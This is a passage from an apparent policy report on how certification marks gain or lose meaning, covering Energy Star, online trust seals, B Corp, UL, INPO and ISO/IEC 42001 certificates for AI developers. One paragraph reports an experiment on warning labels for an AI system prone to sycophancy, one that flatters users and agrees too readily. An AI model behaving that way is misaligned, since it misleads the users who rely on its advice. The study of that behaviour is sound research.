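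The EPA also raised the standard. Energy Star is supposed to identify roughly the most efficient quarter of models, but the EPA estimated that over 87% of standard-sized dishwashers would meet the criteria set in 2008. It projected that 21% would meet the new ones, due to take effect in January 2012. Under the agreement between the two agencies, the EPA considers a revision at least every three years for long-lived products such as household appliances, or when labeled products reach about 35% of sales. This rule is meant to prevent the dilution that occurs when a standard stays the same while the industry catches up with it. Few private schemes would welcome such a rule, since its purpose is to take the label away from most of the products that hold it.

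Energy Star's weakness before the reforms can't have come from fee income. The EPA's Inspector General concluded in 2010 that the programme had tried to maximise the number of qualified products instead of identifying the most efficient ones. Officials have their own reasons to admit everyone when doing so lets them report more partners and larger savings each year.

The EPA asked every manufacturer to sign up again by November 2010 but did not count those that declined, so the number of members that the stricter rules drove away is unknown. In interviews with GAO, some manufacturers said they might reduce their participation because of the cost of testing, while many partners said they needed the label to sell in many markets. By May 2011 the EPA had received certified results for about 10,000 new products. As with ISO 14001 and Ford's suppliers, a mark that buyers insist on seems able to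 become stricter without its membership collapsing, although GAO interviewed only 23 manufacturers, too few to confirm this.

### Badges at the checkout

The best experiments on how buyers read marks concern trust seals in online shops. A large seal provider randomly varied whether shoppers saw its seal and gave the data to academic researchers. *The Value of Third-Party Assurance Seals in Online Retailing* covers 9,098 shopping sessions at one retailer and finds strong evidence that the seal made a purchase more likely. *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) uses a much larger set of the provider's experiments, with over a quarter of a million transactions at 493 retailers. It finds that the seal helped small retailers more than large ones and worked better on new shoppers than on experienced ones. The seal also had a larger effect on expensive baskets,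 but only late in the purchase. Showing more than two seals could reduce sales.

The provider sells seals, so it had an interest in the outcome. Random assignment prevents bias in the comparison within each experiment, but not in the choice of which retailers to test or which data to share.

These experiments show that a seal brings in money, but not that the shops with the seal deserved the extra trust. Özpolat and Jank's results support Edelman's argument that obscure sites have the most to gain from a seal. This is worrying because dishonest new shops gain as well as honest ones, and only the certifier's checks can tell them apart.

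eBay's British site provides evidence on the number of members. Elfenbein, Fisman and McManus (2014), in *Market Structure, Reputation, and the Value of Quality Certification*, compared demand when the same kinds of seller did and did not hold eBay's badge for good service, using changes in status that were close to random. The badge raised demand more in product categories where few other sellers had it, and for sellers with short track records. So each holder's advantage shrinks as the badge spreads, even if the standard for it stays the same. In the club model, that is the crowding that makes the rents of members fall and cheating more tempting.

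Buyers may pay less attention to a common badge merely because it no longer helps them choose between two sellers that both have it, so the finding doesn't mean that they recognise dilution. A buyer who noticed falling standards would discount the badge even where few sellers held it.

There is weaker evidence on whether buyers notice who issued a badge or how strict the issuer is. In January 2013 Baymard, a company that researches the design of online shops, asked 2,510 American adults which of several well-known seals gave them the best sense of trust when paying online. Nearly half had no preference or didn't know. According to Trust Signals' *Do Trust Badges Work?*, a marketing article that summarises Baymard's research, an invented seal did better than some real ones, and seals with the same owner got very different scores. If that is right, people were responding to a familiar name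 or a reassuring design, because the invented seal had no standard behind it. But respondents were only clicking on pictures in a survey, and they may choose differently when their money is at risk.

*Third-Party Certification as an Online Point-of-Purchase Strategy*, Kim's experiment with 209 undergraduates, found that trust carried over from a well-known privacy seal to an unfamiliar website. This main result matches the field experiments. The participants were split across 16 combinations of conditions, with about 13 in each, so the finer results need confirming in a larger study. None of these studies varied the strictness of the scheme behind a seal while keeping the seal's design the same, which is the experiment needed to answer the question properly.

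### Labels on AI systems

Research on AI labels has had mixed results, as research on shopping seals did. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labelling practices, cites one experiment in which labels raised users' trust and contrasts it with an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), which concerns certificates for automated investment advice, cites a 2024 study that found AI certification labels had no effect. Both papers mention a research team that found web seals had no effect on trust and, years later, found a strong effect. Participants in the earlier research may not have known what the seals meant.

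One proposed explanation is a "trust tipping point". According to *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, a label can raise trust in a system that people find somewhat untrustworthy, but adds nothing once they trust it enough. According to *Bridging the Communication Gap*, the effect also weakens for systems that people strongly distrust, so labels work best at moderate levels of trust. Either version would fit the finding that seals help small shops more than large ones, and would support the worry that market leaders in AI have little to gain from a mark.

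People may also take in a label without thinking about what it certifies. Psychologists distinguish between weighing an argument and relying on a quick cue, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* classes labels as cues. Relying on a label is convenient for users, who could hardly read an audit report for every app, but it also means that someone in a hurry may respond in much the same way to a strict certifier's label as to a loose certifier's.

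*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment on warnings rather than certificates. The 2,610 participants used an AI system prone to sycophancy, meaning that it flatters users and agrees too readily. They were split into four groups, which saw no label, a notice that they were dealing with an AI, a warning about sycophancy, or a warning that also described its effects. The plain notice made no detectable difference. The two warnings lowered trust in the system by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the measure. Several of these effects were statistically significant but smaller than 0.15, which the researchers had set before the study as the smallest effect worth caring about. The warnings had little effect on how far the AI's advice swayed people.

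Surveys of trust in certified AI call for caution because people can change their opinion of a system and still do what it recommends. In the shopping experiments, by contrast, seals changed behaviour, but there was no evidence that anyone understood them. This may be because a shopper at the checkout has to decide whether to go ahead, and a seal can tip that decision, while someone talking to a chatbot absorbs its advice gradually without making such a choice.

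People do care who stands behind a label when researchers ask them to discuss labels at length. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI-made images, found that acceptance depended largely on trust in how platforms implement the labels, and that wrong labels easily damaged that trust. These labels disclose where an image came from and don't vouch for a company, but the study suggests that buyers ignore the issuer because they decide quickly, and might consider it if they had more time.

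### How a certificate grows in the telling

A certifier controls the wording of a certificate, but the certified company decides how to advertise it. Suppose a company sells five AI products, and an auditor certifies the management system of the team that builds one of them, a customer-service chatbot. If the company's website then displays the badge beside the words "certified safe AI", it implies that the certificate covers the whole company and guarantees safe products, when the auditor certified only one team's procedures.

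The invented numbers from the beginning can be used to calculate how much this stretching reduces the mark's value. A developer with the small, strict scheme's mark had a 95% chance of being sound, and one picked at random had a 60% chance. If those chances apply to products, and the four uncertified products are no better than average, a buyer who picks one of the five at random has a (95 + 4 × 60) ÷ 5 = 67% chance of getting a sound one. A developer with the large, loose scheme's mark had a 69% chance of being sound. The strict scheme has lost most of its value to this buyer, although it has admitted no new members and changed none of its rules.

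Companies also choose badges by how much revenue they bring in. Trust Signals advises shops to test how much a badge raises revenue and compare the gain with its price, since third-party seals "typically come with certification requirements and annual fees". This is sound advice for a single shop, but it treats the certification requirements, the only part that protects customers, as an expense. If shoppers respond equally to a demanding seal and an easy one, each shop would choose the easy one because it is cheaper, causing adverse selection across the market without any dishonesty.

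In the Energy Star programme, buyers could mistake a manufacturer's partner status for product certification. Becoming a partner meant only that a manufacturer had signed an agreement to follow the rules. The programme was supposed to release its product labels to partners only after they had qualified a product, but GAO's invented companies got access to them earlier, and some labels were openly available on the application forms. Two of the invented companies also received requests from real companies that had found them on the list of partners and wanted to buy their products, including one request for large recurring orders of a power adapter.

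### Rules on what a holder may claim

Scheme owners usually police their marks through licences and trademark law. Enforcement can be slow, and it depends on an organisation that may prefer not to embarrass its members. The EPA has no statutory power to enforce Energy Star's requirements, so it relies on trademark law and its agreements with partners. Those agreements commit both sides to settle conflicts informally if they can. When the Department of Energy ordered LG to take the label off some refrigerators by January 2010, the dispute went to a federal court.

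For management systems, the main restriction is in ISO/IEC 17021-1, the international standard for certifiers. Certifiers must forbid clients to put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, to use it in any way that suggests the product itself passed, or to imply that the certificate covers activities outside its scope. That would rule out the "certified safe AI" line on the imaginary website. The rule is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a box of light bulbs, because people often use the chatbot on the same web page that advertises the company.

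American law mostly punishes deception, as in the case of TRUSTe's skipped reviews. The FTC's Green Guides for environmental advertising go further on seals. Under them, a company that displays a seal without explaining its basis is probably claiming a general environmental benefit, which hardly anyone can prove. A certificate does not excuse the company from having evidence for everything the seal conveys to customers. The guides are advice on how the commission interprets the law, and they do not cover AI safety.

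The European Union has gone from punishing false badges to setting conditions for real ones. Since 2005 its law on unfair commercial practices has prohibited a trader from displaying a quality mark without authorisation. Directive 2024/825, which amends that law and applies from 27 September 2026, adds a ban on sustainability labels that neither come from a public authority nor rest on a certification scheme. The scheme must

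- publish its requirements, and develop them in consultation with experts and stakeholders;
- accept every trader willing and able to meet them, on fair terms;
- have procedures for breaches, including suspension or withdrawal of the label;
- leave the monitoring to a third party that is competent and independent of both the trader and the scheme owner.

The same directive prohibits a company from making an environmental claim about its whole business or a whole product when the claim is true of only one part. The five-product example stretches scope in the same way, but the prohibition covers only environmental claims.

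These conditions would have forced a mark like TRUSTe's to change, since TRUSTe both wrote the rules and checked the members. They would not have affected the Energy Star of 2009, because a label set up by a public authority does not need a certification scheme. The directive also sets no minimum level for the standard, so a scheme can satisfy every condition with requirements that almost any company meets, provided that it publishes them and someone independent checks compliance. Because a scheme must accept every qualified trader, an industry association could not cap its membership to keep profits high, as the one in the club model does.

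The directive's reach into AI is limited in two ways. First, its rules on sustainability labels cover marks that promote a product, process or business by its environmental or social characteristics. The preamble gives human rights, equal treatment and ethical commitments as examples of social characteristics, so a badge for "fair" or "responsible" AI may well be covered, but a badge for protecting model files from theft probably isn't. Second, the directive protects consumers, and a bank that buys an AI system for its staff is not a consumer. EU law also prohibits misleading advertising to businesses, but the list of banned practices that the directive adds to doesn't apply there.

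### Companies that buy AI

A business buyer should be harder to mislead than a shopper. It may have lawyers and engineers, it can spend months on a purchase, and it can ask for the certificate, the statement of scope and sometimes the auditor's report. Participants in the seal experiments had a few minutes at most, so the results probably overstate how much a badge alone would affect a bank's choice of AI supplier. The results also provide little evidence about whether the bank would notice a weak certifier. None of the AI label experiments described here tested how purchasing departments respond to a mark.

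Still, the requests that GAO's invented manufacturers received came from companies, although they were only enquiries and the senders might have checked further before paying. A purchasing department that handles hundreds of suppliers may also treat certification as a box to tick on a form and read marks about as carefully as a shopper does. To test this, researchers could send purchasing staff offers from AI suppliers that differ only in the certifier and the scope on the certificate, and record which suppliers reach the next round.

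The Gujarat results carry over better in one respect, because they concern professionals responding to pay rather than consumers responding to pictures. Auditors with the same staff and equipment gave different answers depending on who chose and paid them, and AI evaluators would probably do the same. But checking evaluators' work this way requires something that a second team can measure again. For example, a central fund could pay a second team to repeat, without warning, a fifth of the tests of how often a model gives dangerous instructions, using the same version of the model. Two honest teams might disagree about whether a company's managers take safety seriously, however, and a bonus for agreeing with the second team would reward guessing its opinion.

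Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms to assign at random, and more volunteered than the experiment could use. For frontier AI, there may be only two or three suitable evaluators for a given test. Random assignment among three would still take the choice away from the developer, which is probably its more important benefit.

Harvard Business School's summary is written for companies that rely on audits of their suppliers, and business buyers of AI are in the same position. They could copy the experiment without waiting for a scheme owner. A group of large customers or insurers could pay into a common fund, assign the evaluators themselves and make the results a condition of purchase. Unlike a plant in Gujarat, a developer could legally refuse, but it would lose those customers. The threat works only if the customers together buy enough to matter to the developer and are prepared to do without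 its model.

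## Case histories of marks that grew: B Corp, Underwriters Laboratories and nuclear power's INPO

The experiments on auditors and badges lasted two years at most, but marks usually gain or lose their meaning over decades, a period that only histories cover. The three histories here concern very different marks. B Corp certifies whole companies on how they treat people and the environment. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) certifies products. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear plants and gives each one a grade that the public never sees.

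These three histories can show how a scheme stayed strict or why it loosened, but not how often either happens. One large scheme that stayed strict is enough to disprove the idea that growth always ruins a mark. All three schemes are famous, two of them because they lasted, whereas few people remember a seal like WebTrust. To estimate how often marks weaken, a researcher would need to draw schemes at random from a register and follow them all, including the ones that closed. A suitable register is the Ecolabel Index, which listed 456 schemes in 2024 (Harrison, *B Corp certification pros and cons*). Several things also change at once in each history, so deciding which mattered takes some judgement.

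### B Corp and the 80 points

B Lab, an American non-profit, began the B Corp scheme in 2006. Its co-founder Andrew Kassoy told Fortune (2020) that at the time "there was no way to distinguish a good company from good marketing". B Lab wrote the standard, owned the mark and checked the applicants, as TRUSTe did.

Until 2026, a B Corp applicant answered more than 200 questions about its governance, workers, community, environment and customers. B Lab checked the answers and awarded up to 200 points, and a company needed 80 to qualify. The median score for ordinary businesses was 50.9, according to Fortune. A member also had to write a commitment to social and environmental goals into its governing documents, pay a yearly fee that rose with its revenue and, in recent years, reapply every three years.

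No area had a minimum score. In a simplified example where each of the five areas carried 40 points, a company with 20 points in each of four areas and none for the environment would pass with 80, while a company with 15 in every area would fail with 75. The mark therefore showed that a company did well on average, by B Lab's weights, but not that it did tolerably in the area a buyer cared about.

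By April 2020 more than 22,000 companies had applied for B Corp certification and 3,285 had qualified. That is about 15%, but it isn't a pass rate, because some of the others had presumably given up or were still waiting for a decision.

B Corp membership grew quickly. *Durability of the B Corp Certification* (Steiner, Faifman and colleagues, 2025) gives member counts up to the end of 2022. The later figures in the table come from Harrison, the BBC's *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*, and Duurzaam Ondernemen's Dutch report *Eerste bedrijven behalen B Corp-certificering onder nieuwe, strengere wereldwijde standaarden*.

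| Date | Members | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2007 | 44 | Steiner and colleagues |
| End of 2012 | 521 | Steiner and colleagues |
| End of 2017 | 2,358 | Steiner and colleagues |
| End of 2022 | 5,749 | Steiner and colleagues |
| 2024 | 8,400 | Harrison |
| 2025 | over 9,600 | BBC |
| June 2026 | over 10,800 | Duurzaam Ondernemen |

The first figure is doubtful because the law firm Mallesons and B Lab itself both count 81 founding members. The other figures imply growth of about 35% a year from 2012 to 2017, about 20% a year from 2017 to 2022, and between 12% and 15% a year since 2024.

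These totals don't show how many companies left. Of the 7,598 companies that B Lab had certified by the end of 2022, 1,849 (24%) no longer held the mark. A quarter of those had gone out of business, but 70% were still trading, so about one in six of all the companies ever certified had carried on without the mark. Steiner and colleagues do not separate companies that lost interest from those that would have failed the next assessment, so the figure could reflect either a mark that companies no longer valued or a standard that was excluding companies that fell short.

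B Lab struggled to check so many applicants. Its backlog passed 6,000 at the end of 2021, when it had fewer than 5,000 members. In 2022 it brought in an outside firm, Genashtim, to help verify applicants, and in 2023 it stopped certifying new companies in regions where it had no partner able to assess them. It evidently did not clear the backlog by approving everyone, but nobody outside B Lab knows whether each check became less thorough.

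### Four disputes over who belongs

B Lab began a campaign in 2020 to attract multinational companies, and more than 90 with revenues above $1 billion have since obtained certification, according to Steiner and colleagues. But B Lab told the BBC that over 96% of members were small or medium-sized, though it declined to say how many were multinationals.

The best-known dispute began in May 2022, when B Lab certified Nespresso, Nestlé's coffee-capsule business. Raval's *The struggle for the soul of the B Corp movement* describes the dismay at Glen Lyon Coffee Roasters, a tiny Scottish firm that had only just earned the same certification. Critics pointed to the waste from capsules and to allegations that some of Nespresso's farmers lived in poverty. Nespresso had also faced accusations in 2020 that suppliers in Guatemala employed young children, and had replied that it had zero tolerance of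 child labour. An open letter of protest to B Lab gathered 33 signatories, according to FoodPrint's *Dr. Bronner's dumped its B Corp certification*. Nespresso answered that it had passed a rigorous assessment of its whole business and supply chain, and B Lab kept it as a member.

B Lab decided differently about Havas, a French advertising group. Four of its agencies, in London, Amsterdam, New York and Malaysia, were certified when Havas won a large contract with the oil company Shell in September 2023. The following month a group of other certified agencies asked B Lab to expel them. DeSmog's *Havas Agencies Lose B Corp Status Over Work For Shell* (2024) puts the group at 22 agencies, while *B Lab Revokes Havas’ B Corp Certification Following Backlash to Shell Contract*, by Clean Creatives, the campaign that organised the complaint, puts it at 27. B Lab withdrew the mark in July 2024, although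 none of the four agencies worked for Shell directly. It had offered to suspend them instead while Havas took remedial steps, but Havas declined.

Buaya (2024) reports that B Lab thought the whole Havas group had to deserve the mark because its agencies shared a brand name. The rule is sensible because a client who sees the badge on Havas London may well credit it to Havas. But it makes certification depend on branding as much as on conduct. It would not have stopped Nespresso, which does not trade under Nestlé's name, and a parent company with a poor record could keep its subsidiaries eligible by naming them differently.

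The Havas case shows that B Lab will publicly expel a prominent member, something TRUSTe hardly ever did. But B Lab relied on other members to complain, and then took about nine months to act. One of the complainants, Chris Norman of the GOOD Agency, told DeSmog that the delay had damaged confidence in the mark. Clean Creatives said that month that it had found five more certified agencies with recent fossil-fuel clients.

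In February 2025 the soap maker Dr. Bronner's, which describes itself as the highest-scoring B Corp, announced that it would not renew its certification. Progressive Grocer's *Dr. Bronner’s Soap Brand to Dump B Corp Certification* reports that the company had signed the letter about Nespresso and had privately warned B Lab in January 2023 that it would probably leave unless the standards changed by 2024. It wanted every large multinational member to obtain outside certification of all its major supply chains. In its statement, the company objected to "sharing the same logo" with multinationals that had a history of ecological and labour problems.

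David Bronner, the chief executive, told the BBC that leaving was unlikely to hurt sales because the brand was strong enough. This fits Edelman's point that trusted companies gain least from a seal. Smaller companies left too. Scrumbles, a British pet food maker, gave up its certification that year and donated the £8,500 annual fee to charity.

Princess Polly, a fast-fashion label, then obtained the mark in July 2025 with 86.8 points, Ragtrader (2025) reports. Its site listed more than 2,000 dresses, mostly polyester, according to The Guardian's *‘You can’t run a certification based on vibes’* (2025). The founder of Bondi Born, a certified swimwear label, told the paper that any company could now be certified if it had enough policies and ticked enough boxes. Princess Polly replied that all its garment factories had valid ethical audits and that it had pledged to cut its carbon emissions.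 B Lab said its certification was holistic and did not evaluate a product or service.

B Lab's answer is accurate, and it explains much of the dispute. Many people judge a clothing company mainly by its clothes, while B Lab also gave points for how the company governed itself and treated its staff. Nobody in these disputes has shown that Princess Polly or Nespresso got the mark by breaking the rules, and the pass score of 80 had not fallen. But a different sort of company was now reaching that score, and critics noticed because they judged the badge by its early holders. The Point, an Australian publication, makes this argument about Patagonia, the clothing company whose reputation may have led people to expect the same of every later member.

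### Admitting large companies in order to change them

B Lab thinks it can do more good by improving large companies than by shutting them out. A multinational can certify its subsidiaries one at a time. Harrison's example is the French food group Danone, whose certified businesses accounted for 82.5% of its sales in 2024. In B Lab's *B Corp Turns 20* (2026), Danone's chief executive says the company has since completed the process worldwide, after about ten years. Angie Farrugia of B Lab's Australian branch told The Point that the mark means a company has agreed to be accountable to an outside standard, not that it is perfect. She added that public anger at new members discourages other companies from starting to improve.

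Critics reply that the badge on a product doesn't show this distinction. Bronner told The Guardian that if B Lab wants to engage questionable companies and make them slightly better, it needs to distinguish them from companies that go much further. Some members also suspect that multinationals want the mark mainly for its marketing value.

The two sides disagree more about the mark's purpose than about the facts. As with ISO 14001, admitting poor performers may reduce harm while making the badge a worse guide for shoppers. A scheme with two or three grades could both reduce harm and guide shoppers, but B Lab has one badge and publishes only summary scores for each area, which few shoppers will look up.

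B Lab's case also needs evidence that large companies change because they join. Danone's certification shows that it met the standard, but a company might have made the same improvements without certification, or might already have been close to 80 points. In its anniversary figures, B Lab reports that over 95% of members stayed in operation during the COVID-19 pandemic, against 88% of comparable firms. But companies able to spend months on an application were probably healthier to begin with, and survival doesn't measure how well a company treats its workers. B Lab also estimates on the same page that global warming would be 0.5°C lower by 2100 if every business adopted environmental practices as often as B Corps do, but this doesn't show how certification affects the companies that have it.

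### Minimum requirements and an outside certifier

B Lab published new standards in April 2025, after a review that began in 2020. They abolish the points total. A company must now meet minimum requirements in each of seven areas:

- purpose and stakeholder governance
- fair work
- justice, equity, diversity and inclusion
- human rights
- climate action
- environmental stewardship and circularity
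- government affairs and collective action

A company can no longer make up for failing one requirement by doing well on others. Meeting every requirement can be much harder than reaching an average score. If a company had a 90% chance of meeting the minimum in each of the seven areas, and the areas were unrelated, it would have only a 48% chance of meeting all seven. A well-run company will tend to do well in several areas, so its actual chance would be higher.

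Large companies face more requirements than small ones, and every member must show improvement at reviews after three and five years. An outside certifier now does the checking, a change The Grocer attributes to the EU's Directive 2024/825 on sustainability labels.

The Grocer also found the new standards lenient in places. A company that misses its climate targets, or finds human-rights violations in its supply chain, must record the lessons and update its strategy, but the rules do not mention withdrawing the mark. Aneisha Soobroyen, the head of Scrumbles, argued that this leaves room for greenwashing. Weak penalties also invite cheating in the club model. But a company that expected to lose the mark whenever it reported a violation would have a reason not to look for any.

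Few companies have gone through B Corp's new certification process so far. *Certifying on the New B Lab Standards* (Brown, 2025) gave January 2026 as the planned date for the first renewals and March for the first new members. Nine companies had passed by June. *New chapter for B Corp* (Sillitoe, 2026) reports that the first 20 in Britain had passed by early September, out of more than 3,000 British members. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, members had until September 2026 to renew or sign a promise to do so later. The Grocer expected the changeover to last until at least 2028.

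The continued rise in membership, to over 10,800, is not evidence that members accept the stricter rules, because nearly all of them earned their certification under the old ones. Better evidence will come from how many multinationals and how many low scorers leave, fail or change what they do when they have to renew.

One sign of weaker demand is that the number of beauty products advertised online as B Corp fell by more than 6,000 between the third quarters of 2023 and 2025, according to the market-research firm Euromonitor. A few companies with long product lists could account for much of that drop, and the count does not show whether they lost the mark or stopped mentioning it. Certified companies probably still do better than average on B Lab's own questions, but nobody has tested members and non-members on the same independent measure, as SiteAdvisor did for TRUSTe.

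### Underwriters Laboratories and tests that anyone can repeat

UL's mark has a far narrower meaning than B Corp's, which is a large part of why it lasted. A manufacturer submits samples of a product, such as a toaster, and engineers test them against a published standard for that type of product. They may overload the circuit, block the vents or check whether a person could touch a live part. If the samples pass, the manufacturer may put the mark on every unit it makes to the same design. UL's inspectors visit the factory without warning, typically four times a year, to compare the units being made with the design on file. The manufacturer pays for the tests and the visits.

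William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, came to Chicago to inspect the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair. Electricity was new and buildings kept catching fire, and in 1894 he opened the testing bureau that became UL. Its mark has grown more than any other scheme described so far, spreading from electrical fittings to fire doors, extinguishers, household appliances and many other products. By the 2010s it was appearing on more than 20 billion products a year, according to UL.

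Manufacturers' fees have provided most of UL's funding for about a century, so it has the same conflict of interest that corrupted the auditors in Gujarat. Several things have kept that conflict in check.

Insurers founded UL and supported its early work. If UL approved a dangerous heater and a house burned down, an insurer paid the claim. Unlike a shopper, an insurer with thousands of policies can also see which products are involved in fires. The insurers who relied on the mark therefore had the ability and a reason to learn from experience, which the buyers in Edelman's model of slow learning mostly lacked.

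Building codes then made the mark hard to do without. The first National Electrical Code appeared in 1897, and states and cities wrote later editions into law. Local inspectors usually accept equipment that a recognised laboratory has listed and may refuse equipment without a listing. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace-safety regulator, also requires approval for most electrical equipment at work. UL certification is voluntary in the sense that no law names UL, but a manufacturer of circuit breakers without a listing from any recognised laboratory would have very few customers. The listing doesn't lose value as more manufacturers get one, because inspectors still ask for it. UL can therefore turn a manufacturer down or raise a standard without losing most of its business.

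The factory visits guard against a manufacturer sending good samples for testing and selling bad products. They resemble the unannounced re-checks in Gujarat. Any competent laboratory can also buy the same toaster, run the same test and expect the same result, and a rival manufacturer has a motive to do so. An auditor's opinion of whether a company has a good purpose is much harder to contradict.

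These protections have failed at times. Federal Pacific Electric was a major American manufacturer of circuit breakers, which cut off power before an overloaded wire overheats. In 1980 its new owner, Reliance Electric, disclosed that Federal Pacific had used deceptive practices to get UL's approval for its breakers. Millions of them were already in American homes. The tests were repeatable, but that protects buyers only if someone independent repeats them on units from ordinary stock. Household use may not reveal the fault, because a house with a defective breaker may go for decades without an overload.

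More recently, products that no standard covered put strain on the UL mark. Self-balancing scooters, sold as hoverboards, began catching fire in late 2015. UL said it had certified no hoverboards, but some had a certified component, such as a charger, and a buyer could easily mistake the mark on the charger for a mark on the whole device. UL then wrote a standard for the complete electrical system. In February 2016 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator, told manufacturers and shops that scooters should meet it. UL had a demanding test with a regulator's support within months of the first widely reported fires, while B Lab's review took five years. UL could move faster partly because its subject was narrower and people agree that a scooter shouldn't catch fire.

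UL also lost its near-monopoly. In 1988 OSHA set up a programme to recognise other laboratories, and about twenty now compete to certify products, often against standards that UL wrote. Becker and Milbourn's work on credit ratings gives a reason to worry about this, because manufacturers can now look for the cheapest or most lenient laboratory. But the laboratories compete on price and speed while applying the same written test, and OSHA audits them, whereas a credit rating agency can shade its judgement without breaking any rule.

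Commercial pressure on UL has grown since. Its testing business became a for-profit company in 2012 and, as UL Solutions, sold shares to the public in 2024, though a non-profit parent kept control. The company has also begun to certify AI, where the tests are less settled. On ordinary electrical goods, the mark still means that a sample passed a known test and that someone checks the factory. Nearly every serious manufacturer of plugs or lamps has the mark, so its absence may be more informative than its presence, as in the earlier example of a large scheme.

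### INPO, the grade the public never sees

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission under John Kemeny urged the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded INPO that December, and every company that operated a nuclear plant in the United States soon joined. INPO has therefore never had to choose whom to admit, and it could not make its membership look better by leaving out a bad plant.

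INPO gives each plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5, rather than a badge. About every two years, a team of roughly twenty INPO staff and experienced operators from other companies spends two weeks at the plant. They watch control-room crews and maintenance work, interview staff and look for bad habits as well as broken rules. A visiting operator who runs the same kind of reactor elsewhere is hard to fool, and often takes ideas back to their own plant. INPO grades against a standard of excellence, not the legal minimum, so plants that comply with every regulation can still get a poor grade.

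In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO from the inside, explains why utilities accepted INPO's oversight. After Three Mile Island, every utility understood that an accident at the worst plant could close the best one, because the public and politicians would not distinguish between operators. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, yet their industry's Responsible Care program achieved little. Unlike them, nuclear operators also had money at stake in one another's conduct and a regulator that could close them.

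Some of the financial pressure on INPO's members came through insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from a reactor accident exceeds the operator's own cover, the owners of all the other reactors must contribute, up to a limit that is now more than $150 million for each reactor. The utilities also insure their plants jointly through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own. It requires INPO membership and takes INPO's grades into account when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO would have to insure its plants elsewhere, and one with a poor grade pays higher premiums every year. Bad performance therefore costs a member money even if INPO never expels it. A threat of expulsion would not be credible, because the industry needs every member's money.

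INPO keeps the grades secret from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, where those whose plants got poor grades have to face the others. Secrecy makes plant staff more willing to admit mistakes to the visiting team, since a newspaper report could end careers and lead to lawsuits. Public Citizen's Critical Mass Energy Project spent years in court trying to obtain INPO's reports on safety incidents from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which held copies. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them confidential because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

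This arrangement is nearly the opposite of the publicity that van 't Veld and Kotchen recommend. It can work because chief executives, the insurer and the NRC already know the grades and can act on them. For everyone else, INPO membership carries no information, because every operator is a member.

INPO is backed by the NRC, which stations inspectors permanently at each plant and can shut a plant down. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to close after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had privately criticised the plant's management for years, without much effect. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board of directors, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees treats the episode as a turning point in INPO's willingness to use its influence, but INPO succeeded only after the NRC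 had closed the plant.

INPO has missed serious problems too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the coolant. Both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant while the damage was growing. INPO followed up in 2004 with principles on safety culture, meaning how an organisation weighs safety against production and whether people feel able to raise concerns.

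No American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island in 1979. The average reactor ran at under 60% of its capacity in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, partly because unplanned shutdowns became rare. It is hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because the NRC tightened its rules in the same years and companies gained experience. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no uncertified plants for comparison. Rees's account of how INPO influences managers is persuasive, but it covers only one industry.

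INPO may depend on conditions that some other industries lack. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, a presidential commission advised oil companies to create a similar safety institute, independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API), which lobbies for them. The industry instead set up its Center for Offshore Safety within the API. Oil companies compete for the same drilling sites and have technical secrets to protect, whereas most nuclear utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies that lost nothing by helping one another. Several bodies proposed for AI take INPO as a model, but AI developers also compete with one another, for customers and staff, and no law like Price-Anderson makes one of them pay for another's accident.

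## The certificates AI developers hold now

The marks that AI developers can display in late 2026 are all less than three years old, so they lack the long records of UL and INPO. The best known is a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems that ISO and IEC published in December 2023. An article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as holders and describes the certificate as AI's first global trust mark. Newer marks cover AI agents, products that contain AI, and AI in health care.

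### What an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines

To qualify, a company must assign responsibility for its AI, assess the risks, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. It also writes a statement of applicability, which lists the standard's controls and explains which ones the company applies. The audit has two stages. In the first, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, the auditor reviews documents such as the policies, the methods for assessing risks and impacts, and the statement of applicability. In the second, the auditor checks whether the company does what the documents describe. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two.

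NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's national accreditor, reproduces the rules for certifiers. An auditor has to establish whether the management system is effective, whether the company has identified the controls its own risk assessment calls for, and whether it has achieved its own objectives. A company that aims to answer every report of a dangerous chatbot reply within five days, and does so, has met that objective however many dangerous replies there were. The auditor would expect the company to track the number and act on it, but the standard sets no maximum. Under these rules, the audit is also not a check of legal compliance.

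The certificate does not show how well a model behaves. CEPA notes, for example, that the certificate doesn't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude. ISO 14001 has the same limit. Plants certified under it broke the law less often but did not pollute much less.

An auditor also may not see everything. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company needs to withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. If the certifier decides it can't audit the company without that material, it must postpone the audit until the company grants access. Otherwise the audit goes ahead, and a buyer would not normally learn what the company withheld.

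### Rules for the certifiers

ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, came out in July 2025. Anthropic obtained its certificate that January, and Microsoft had one for its Copilot assistant by March, so some of the most prominent holders got their certificates before there was an international standard for certifiers.

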